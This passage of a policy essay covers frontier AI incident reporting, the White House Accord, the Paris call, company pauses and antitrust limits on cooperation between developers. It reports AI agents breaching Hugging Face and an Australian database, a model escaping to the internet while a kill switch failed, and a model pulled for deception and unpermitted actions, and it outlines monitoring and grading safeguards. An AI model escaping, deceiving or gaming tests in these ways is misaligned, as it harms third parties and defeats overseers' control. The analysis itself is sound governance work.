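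The deception trigger is less clear-cut. The law exempts only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Mission Local implies a broader exception when it describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. A prosecutor could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to avoid its controls, but would also have to show that they did so in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, so Snow's reading may well be right.

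GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, reports that OpenAI notified European authorities of the breach. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not name cyberattacks, although one might qualify by causing serious harm to property. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them. OpenAI had signed the Code and may have preferred to notify the authorities rather than argue over the definition. The Commission could not yet fine OpenAI, because its power to do so began on 2 August.

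The public learned most of the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it gave access to. One of them, METR, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This differs somewhat from OpenAI's first explanation, and the difference could affect how a developer designs its next test.

But according to Mission Local, the investigators had agreed not to examine when OpenAI knew about the problem or whether it acted appropriately on what it knew. They could therefore explain the agents' behaviour much better than the company's, and could not establish whether staff had missed earlier warnings or how quickly managers responded once they understood the problem.

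OpenAI might have had good reasons for the limit. Staff may talk more openly about the technology if the investigators are not also judging their conduct, and a company that expects lawsuits will be careful about what it hands over. But the company under investigation decided which questions the investigators could ask. Any voluntary investigation can have this problem, because the company can refuse all access if it dislikes the terms.

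### GovAI's proposals and California's response

GovAI concluded that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that someone independent investigates them, or that other developers learn from them. Even in Europe, where the authorities knew about the Hugging Face breach, no rule required an independent investigation or made developers routinely share the lessons with the industry.

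The brief, published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to find out whose agent took an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
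7. Make developers plan how to fix the failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons.

GovAI wants law for nearly all of this, but developers could start on some of it voluntarily. They could agree on a method for labelling their agents' traffic, and the American practices already include advice on preserving evidence. The third recommendation would be harder to achieve by agreement, as the Hugging Face investigations showed. The sixth needs law if the developer fears regulators or outside plaintiffs.

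Near misses are the hardest category to define. A vague legal definition could bring in thousands of trivial reports, since a cautious lawyer will advise a client to report anything doubtful. A narrow one would let developers decide that their own close calls did not qualify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the design choices California has to make early. It also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. An office with few technical staff could struggle to do both if it suddenly received many more reports.

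On the same day that GovAI published its brief, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks (quoted in CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). California published its recommendations on 18 November, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). They are proposals for legislation, so SB 53's existing threshold stays in place until the legislature changes it.

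### What makes aviation reporting work

Wong cited aviation as a model for his pilot. The American system began after a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss could have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

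The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before they share the lessons. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports.

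Reporting is voluntary, but FAA rules give pilots a strong reason to do it. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, the FAA may not use a report to NASA in enforcement action against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still normally waive the penalty if the pilot:

- reported to NASA within ten days,
- did not break the rule deliberately, and
- has not been found in violation during the previous five years.

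The FAA can offer pilots protection for reporting their mistakes only because it has the power to penalise them. NIST cannot offer AI developers the same protection, because it does not license them and cannot fine them. California could promise not to penalise a developer that reported early, but under SB 53 that would spare the developer at most $1 million per violation, and it would not stop a customer from suing.

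A neutral recipient is easier to arrange. Like NASA, CAISSI has technical staff and no power to punish. But it also promotes American technology, and foreign developers may not want to report their failures to CAISSI or the NSA. Wong's pilot would need recipients that companies in several countries trust.

Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if a report describes the size of a test and the unusual way an agent escaped, people in the industry may guess which company sent it. The recipient could hold reports back and publish only general lessons, but other developers would then get less detail, later.

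ASRS deals with mistakes and near misses, but accidents follow different rules. An American aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. Congress made the board independent of the FAA and gave it power to inspect wreckage, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify. Nobody may limit the board's questions the way OpenAI limited its investigators' questions. Federal law also bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the board to say frankly what went wrong.

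GovAI's plan would depart from this division by making near-miss reports compulsory, which may suit AI better. A pilot who keeps quiet about a mistake knows that the co-pilot or an air traffic controller may report it, whereas a developer may be the only witness to its own near miss. However, a compulsory system relies on the developer to recognise and admit to a near miss, so it would probably still need the legal protection that makes ASRS attractive.

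Aviation also has a treaty for accidents that involve more than one country. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an accident happens opens an inquiry, and the country where the aircraft is registered may send observers. Later rules under the convention give the country that designed or built the aircraft a right to take part, and make prevention, not blame, the sole purpose of the investigation. AI has no equivalent treaty, so when one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian health database, Australia had none under which to open an inquiry and call on the United States to take part. CNA reports that Australian leaders were considering "law enforcement and legislative responses".

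## Agreeing on safety practices, and whether promises are kept

Reporting an incident makes AI safer only if developers then change how they work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended that developers store records of what their agents do in a form nobody can alter. The recommendation is part of guidelines it released on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

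This is guidance, which describes a practice and leaves developers free to ignore it. If a developer announces that it will store all its agents' records this way, it has made a commitment. If an outside auditor then tries to alter some of the records and fails, the auditor has verified the practice, at least for those records. Developers and governments have produced plenty of guidance and commitments, but much less verification.

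### Guidance that might become a standard

In 2023, nobody had yet established best practice for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The AI Security Institute offered to help establish it on 12 October 2026, arguing that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks. It was especially concerned about risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives examples: employees may misuse an unreleased model, thieves may steal it, or the model may take harmful actions on its own.

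AISI plans to base its best-practice advice on its three years of testing models and its work with CAISSI. The advice will not be mandatory, and a standards body would have to approve any formal standard based on it, so AISI's influence depends on whether developers find the advice useful.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, took a firmer line on the same day. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and promised to legislate where necessary. However, the legal change the government was exploring would help protect hospitals and other essential services from AI-related risks, rather than regulate how developers train their models.

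OpenAI's guidelines give an idea of how detailed safety practices can be. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI recommends that developers:

- penalise a model for exploiting faults in its test environment
- track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress
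- hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that grades it
- use versions of the model that are still in training to attack its sandbox, the closed environment that contains it
- monitor agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically.

The advice about reasoning is meant to keep it informative for the overseers who want to read it. If the grading software also reads it, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continues to cheat, and the overseers would lose a useful warning.

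An auditor could check some of these practices fairly easily, such as whether the grading software can read the reasoning. The thresholds are harder to audit because each developer chooses its own. OpenAI expects the practices to change as it learns more. It calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, an "aspirational north star". Formal standards may be too slow to keep up with these changes, so AISI has good reason to begin with best practice.

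Following this kind of advice can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If running those models costs $100 million a year, monitoring might cost another $20 million. A competitor that skips the monitoring saves that money, which is the temptation in the compliance game described earlier.

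### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. They promised to meet regularly and set safety standards. They also promised four layers of control, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

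1. Internal controls track a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors reviews the audit reports and makes the company fix what they reveal.

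The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts adds that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, they promised that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the outside auditors and announce how they plan to put the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

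Outsiders can check most of these milestones if the companies cooperate. For example, a company can show that it has hired an auditor by naming the firm. It is harder to tell whether the audit is any good. Companies are due to hire auditors a month before they set the minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have little to check the controls against. The standards will also be internal, so two companies could set very different ones and both pass.

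The board committee that reads the audit reports is part of the company. Directors who have read a bad report will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the problem, which may push them to act. But customers and governments will learn little from the audits unless the companies publish the results or a law requires it.

### The Paris call

The governments that signed the Paris call on 9 November 2026 were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four civil society organisations. Some of the companies are not known for frontier models. Black Forest Labs mainly makes image generators, and Synthesia makes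 video avatars.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) uses a statement from the French presidency to describe the commitments. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The presidency's statement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

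| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Six | Ten |
| **Main content** | Controls and audits inside each company | A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk; early warnings about incidents |
| **What the public should see** | Announcement of a process for internal controls | Known risks of each model; non-sensitive test results in a shared repository |
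| **Deadlines** | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| **Penalties** | None | None announced |

The common framework is supposed to build on the Network's work, but that work does not yet cover the hardest parts. The Paris signatories want evaluations to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control. Evaluators would need agent tests or studies of how much a model helps people for much of this, and the Network left both out of its July guidance.

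The repository will be easier to set up. Outsiders will be able to see which companies contribute, but not whether a company has withheld an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive.

BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris call. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. None of their countries signed. The European Union had no official representative at the talks.

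Britain's absence from the list is odd because it coordinates the Network, and it does not seem hostile to the project. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise and wants AI to be a leading topic when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on evaluating risks but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways. The call remains open, so both countries could still join.

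### Scoring earlier promises

In July 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included having experts test their models before release and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored all 16 companies on whether public evidence showed they had done what they promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, which means the other five averaged about 54%.

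These scores depend on what companies disclose as well as on what they do. A company that kept 80% of its promises but published evidence for only half of those would score 40%, while a company that kept 50% and published evidence for all of those would score 50%. The problem is particularly serious for security, because a careful company may not want to describe its defences to thieves. The 11 zeros therefore show only that the public could not tell whether these companies had protected their weights.

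At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made promises, including one that was easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. According to Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, each company had to state in its framework which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks within its thresholds.

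Four more companies later made the same commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published a policy by December 2025. Its list includes ten of the original 16 but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. Some of these six may have thought they had no frontier model to write a policy for. Mistral has since signed the Paris call as well.

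A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. It was written by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, one of the civil society groups that later signed the Paris call. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. The companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept or say what level of capability would make them pause development.

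SaferAI's criteria are demanding, and another group might have chosen easier ones. The study graded only the companies' written policies, so a company could score well for a policy it ignored, or badly for a vague policy that its staff applied carefully.

Outsiders can sometimes spot a possible breach. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments. The two sides disagreed about what Google had promised, but anyone could look up when the model and the safety information came out. A promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the developer may be the only one who knows what it is training and how dangerous its staff think the model is.

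### Anthropic changes its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, added a condition to that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

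Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy replaces the old promise with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe the company's safety plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks of its models.

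Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he understood the decision but saw it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals continue. But the promise then lapses when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety. Other developers had made similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

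Anthropic announced a new policy rather than secretly breaking the old one, so a scorecard that compares a company's conduct with its current policy might show no breach before or after the change. The Seoul commitments are harder to rewrite because many companies made them together, but each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers still slowed down several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the company's commitment to step in when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security rules imposed significant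 costs and delays on its research.

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an automatic kill switch also failed that day, and that the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a system that it says can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

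A week or so later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Tech.eu reports that Anthropic also held back the full release of a model it considered too dangerous for the public.

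These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and it gave up a model that it had presumably spent a lot of money to train. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days earlier, so OpenAI also passed up a chance to respond to a rival.

But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had already embarrassed it by attacking another company, and a further escape could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Altman described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal business decision, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI may therefore have withheld it only to protect its sales.

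How much an observer can learn about a developer from a pause depends on how much the developer loses by pausing. Suppose a developer is either committed, and will usually pause even when it would lose a lot, or opportunistic, and will usually pause only when it would lose little. An observer who knows nothing else gives each possibility a 50% chance. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how much the observer should learn from seeing a pause.

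| | Chance that a committed developer pauses | Chance that an opportunistic developer pauses | Chance that a developer that paused is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pause | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Costly pause | 80% | 10% | 89% |

When a company loses little by pausing, the pause gives observers almost no new evidence. A pause that loses the company a lot is much stronger evidence, but outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. The size of the loss depends on how close the competitors are, how much the model would have earned, and whether the company could use the computers for something else in the meantime.

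Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. Companies can take credit for pausing, but they have no reason to announce that they considered a pause and decided against it. The public record will therefore tend to make developers look more cautious than they are. It is fairly good evidence of whether companies publish their frameworks, but poor evidence of whether they hold back when a competitor is about to overtake them.

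Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back any new top-level model until the end of 2026, unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or another developer caught up. These exceptions would reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back. Anthropic could adopt this policy alone, but a formal agreement with OpenAI might break competition law.

### Letting outsiders watch

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Fladgate, he proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to AI companies to verify safety measures. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

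Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw less need for coordination and argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

Embedded evaluators could learn things that no scorecard can measure. If they see the training logs every day, they can tell whether a run really stopped, and they may notice if managers overrule a warning. They would also see some of the occasions when a company could have paused but did not.

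How much the public learns would depend on the evaluators' contract. An embedded evaluator who accepted the same limits as the Hugging Face investigators could confirm that OpenAI had stopped a training run, but could not say whether the company should have stopped it sooner. The company could also end the arrangement, just as Anthropic changed its promise to pause.

Government testers have a similar weakness. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and the power to stop.

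## Competition law and agreements between rival developers

A developer would find it easier to slow down if its competitors promised to slow down too, but competition law may forbid such an agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. Both apply to informal understandings as well as contracts, and it is no defence that the firms agreed voluntarily.

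A price-fixing cartel has much the same payoffs as the compliance game. Firms earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can earn even more by secretly undercutting the others. The methods that help developers keep a safety rule, such as checking one another's plans and punishing breaches, would also help a cartel keep prices high. Competition authorities are therefore suspicious of rivals who watch each other closely, whatever reason they give.

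### The rule of reason and the safety motive

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, now a three-step test of whether an agreement does competition more harm than good.

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
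2. The defendants show that it also benefits competition, perhaps by making possible a product that none of them could build alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

A safety motive is not enough for an agreement to pass these tests. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition is itself unreasonable.

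Under this ruling, developers can still argue that a safety standard gives customers a better product, but it is much harder for them to argue that competition makes everyone reckless and that the public would be better off with less of it. The case for a joint slowdown rests mostly on the second argument, because the people at risk are often not the developers' customers. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that the 1978 case arguably bars agencies from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of another kind.

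European law is a little more flexible. In 2002 the EU Court of Justice let the Dutch bar restrict partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the restriction served the proper practice of law. In 2023 the court clarified that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition.

### Sharing vulnerabilities and incidents

Developers take the least antitrust risk when they warn each other about technical dangers. If one finds a prompt that defeats its model's safeguards and tells the others, all of them can fix the weakness and still compete on everything else. A court would apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle at the first step, which is to show harm to competition.

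The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, took a similar position on computer security in a joint policy statement in April 2014. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, the statement covers technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. The agencies considered properly designed sharing of this kind unlikely to harm competition, and distinguished it from sharing prices, costs, output or business plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the exchange of certain cyber-threat information from competition law.

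An AI incident report can contain both kinds of information. If an agent escapes during training, a full account may reveal what the unreleased model can do, how much computing power it used and when the developer hopes to release it. A developer can lower the risk by removing these details, or by sending the full report to an independent body that passes on only the technical lesson.

Some information-sharing also serves the companies' own interests. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on that effort but told Semafor that his staff monitored collaboration in AI (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

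### Writing common tests

Common test methods are usually lawful too, and courts judge them under the rule of reason. The risk increases when a committee member can use the method against a competitor, as happened at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

ASME writes a widely used safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and had started to win customers from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the part of the code covering such devices. In 1971 he and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then drafted ASME's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply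 to customers, and Hydrolevel's business suffered badly.

ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but in 1982 the Supreme Court held it liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority and it was in the best position to prevent the abuse. An AI standards body could face similar liability if a committee chair who works for one developer answers a question about a rival's test harness by ruling that it does not comply. Customers may take that ruling as the body's impartial view.

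In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against a member of a standards body. The National Fire Protection Association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Allied Tube and other steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. A jury awarded the plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. Allied Tube argued that it had only been lobbying, since many state and local governments turned the code into law. The Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a stake in the result.

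The IETF's rough consensus process offers some protection against recruiting people to sway a decision, because a hundred recruits with no technical argument should not change the outcome. ISO's national votes offer less protection. Either body would still need rules on conflicts of interest, written reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal.

Two American statutes reduce the legal risk for those who notify the antitrust agencies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 extended a 1984 law on joint research to joint production. Courts must apply the rule of reason to ventures the Act covers. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual three times the loss. The Standards Development Organization Advancement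 Act of 2004 gave standards bodies the same treatment for writing standards and checking products against them.

Each statute has gaps that matter for AI. The 2004 Act covers only bodies that are open, balance the interests involved, operate by consensus, and provide due process and appeals. A closed group of frontier developers might not qualify. Even when a body qualifies, the limit on damages does not extend to a company that takes part in a violation and stands to profit from it, so McDonnell & Miller would still have faced triple damages in *Hydrolevel*.

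The 1993 Act would suit a joint testing laboratory, since it covers experiments and the exchange of research results. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. Rivals could therefore register a laboratory that studies dangerous models, but the registration would not protect a promise to slow their own work. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls existing statutory protection only partial.

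Sending data through an outside evaluator does not alone remove the antitrust risk for developers. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had given private data to the same pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The court found it plausible that the hotels had colluded, partly because each allegedly knew that its competitors were also supplying data. The federal appeals court that covers California had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. An evaluator that collects test results from several developers should not pass one company's plans to another or recommend when developers release their models.

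### Certification that shuts out non-members

A certificate can help customers find a safer model, but it can also keep a competitor out of the market. The danger is greatest if customers or suppliers will deal only with certified companies. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue the American Gas Association, which had refused to give the company's burner a seal of approval. The company alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas utilities would not supply fuel for unapproved burners.

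Suppose the leading developers set up a certificate and persuade cloud companies to host only certified models. The arrangement may well survive review under the rule of reason if a developer outside the group can take the test on the same terms and at a reasonable price. That developer has a much stronger antitrust case if only members can take the test, or if it requires a harness that only members own.

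The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe standards that normally do not restrict competition. Four conditions have to hold:

- Anyone affected by the standard can take part in writing it.
- The procedure is transparent, so outsiders can follow the work.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Anyone who wants to use it can get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

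An agreement that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the Commission would have to examine its effects. The third condition is a problem for AI safety standards. An IETF protocol meets it easily because nobody promises to use the protocol. Developers who promise each other to follow a safety standard do not meet it, but without that promise the standard may do little.

Smaller companies have already complained about exclusion. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He wanted to know who would write the safety rules, but did not object to the rules themselves. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

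Restricting access to dangerous models also raises competition concerns. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its members access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public so that they could look for security flaws. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, cites an analysis arguing that this could violate the Sherman Act. A supplier can normally choose its customers, so the argument would be stronger if the members had decided together whom to exclude. Published entry criteria, applied by someone who does not compete with the applicants, would reduce the risk.

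### Agreeing on release dates or a joint slowdown

In September, Amodei proposed that developers agree on "capability checkpoints". For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before going further. According to Holland & Knight, he also suggested limits on the computing power used in training and on the use of AI to improve AI.

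A court could treat limits like these as an agreement to restrict output, and if it saw no other purpose, it could find them unlawful without weighing their benefits. The developers would have a stronger case if the limit was a necessary part of a wider joint project. Suppose two companies build a shared test facility and agree not to release a model while it is being tested there, because a changed model would spoil the experiment. A court might accept that delay, but would be much less likely to accept a standalone promise by both companies to release nothing for six months.

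The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia want to keep this defence narrow. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports their view that a restriction accompanying a lawful project must be reasonably necessary to the project's purpose. They also oppose special exceptions for particular industries.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to hold back technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, among other things, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other agreements, such as a standard design for the filler neck.

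The carmakers' case shows that an agreement about technical development can be illegal even if nobody discusses prices, and that the same engineers can make both lawful and unlawful agreements. It does not show how the Commission would judge an agreement to make AI safer, because the carmakers' agreement made their products dirtier.

The simplest safeguard is for each developer to decide alone. OpenAI could pause its training runs in 2026 without any antitrust problem because it did not need a competitor's consent. Conditional announcements are slightly riskier. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used an investor call to describe the terms on which it would stop competing with a rival for customers. The rival had not accepted, but the FTC considered the invitation itself unlawful. A developer that publicly offers to hold back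 its next model if a named competitor does the same should probably get legal advice first.

Developers can also ask the government to set the limit. American law generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule, and obeying a regulator is not an agreement between companies.

### The dispute of September 2026

Amodei knew that his proposal might be illegal. He wrote that the government did not need to take part in developers' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

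The most prominent current and former enforcers saw little need for an exemption, though for different reasons. Mondaq quotes four of them.

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading developers wanted protection from competitors.
- Lina Khan, his immediate predecessor, said that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products.
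- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the existing framework could accommodate work on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran that division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

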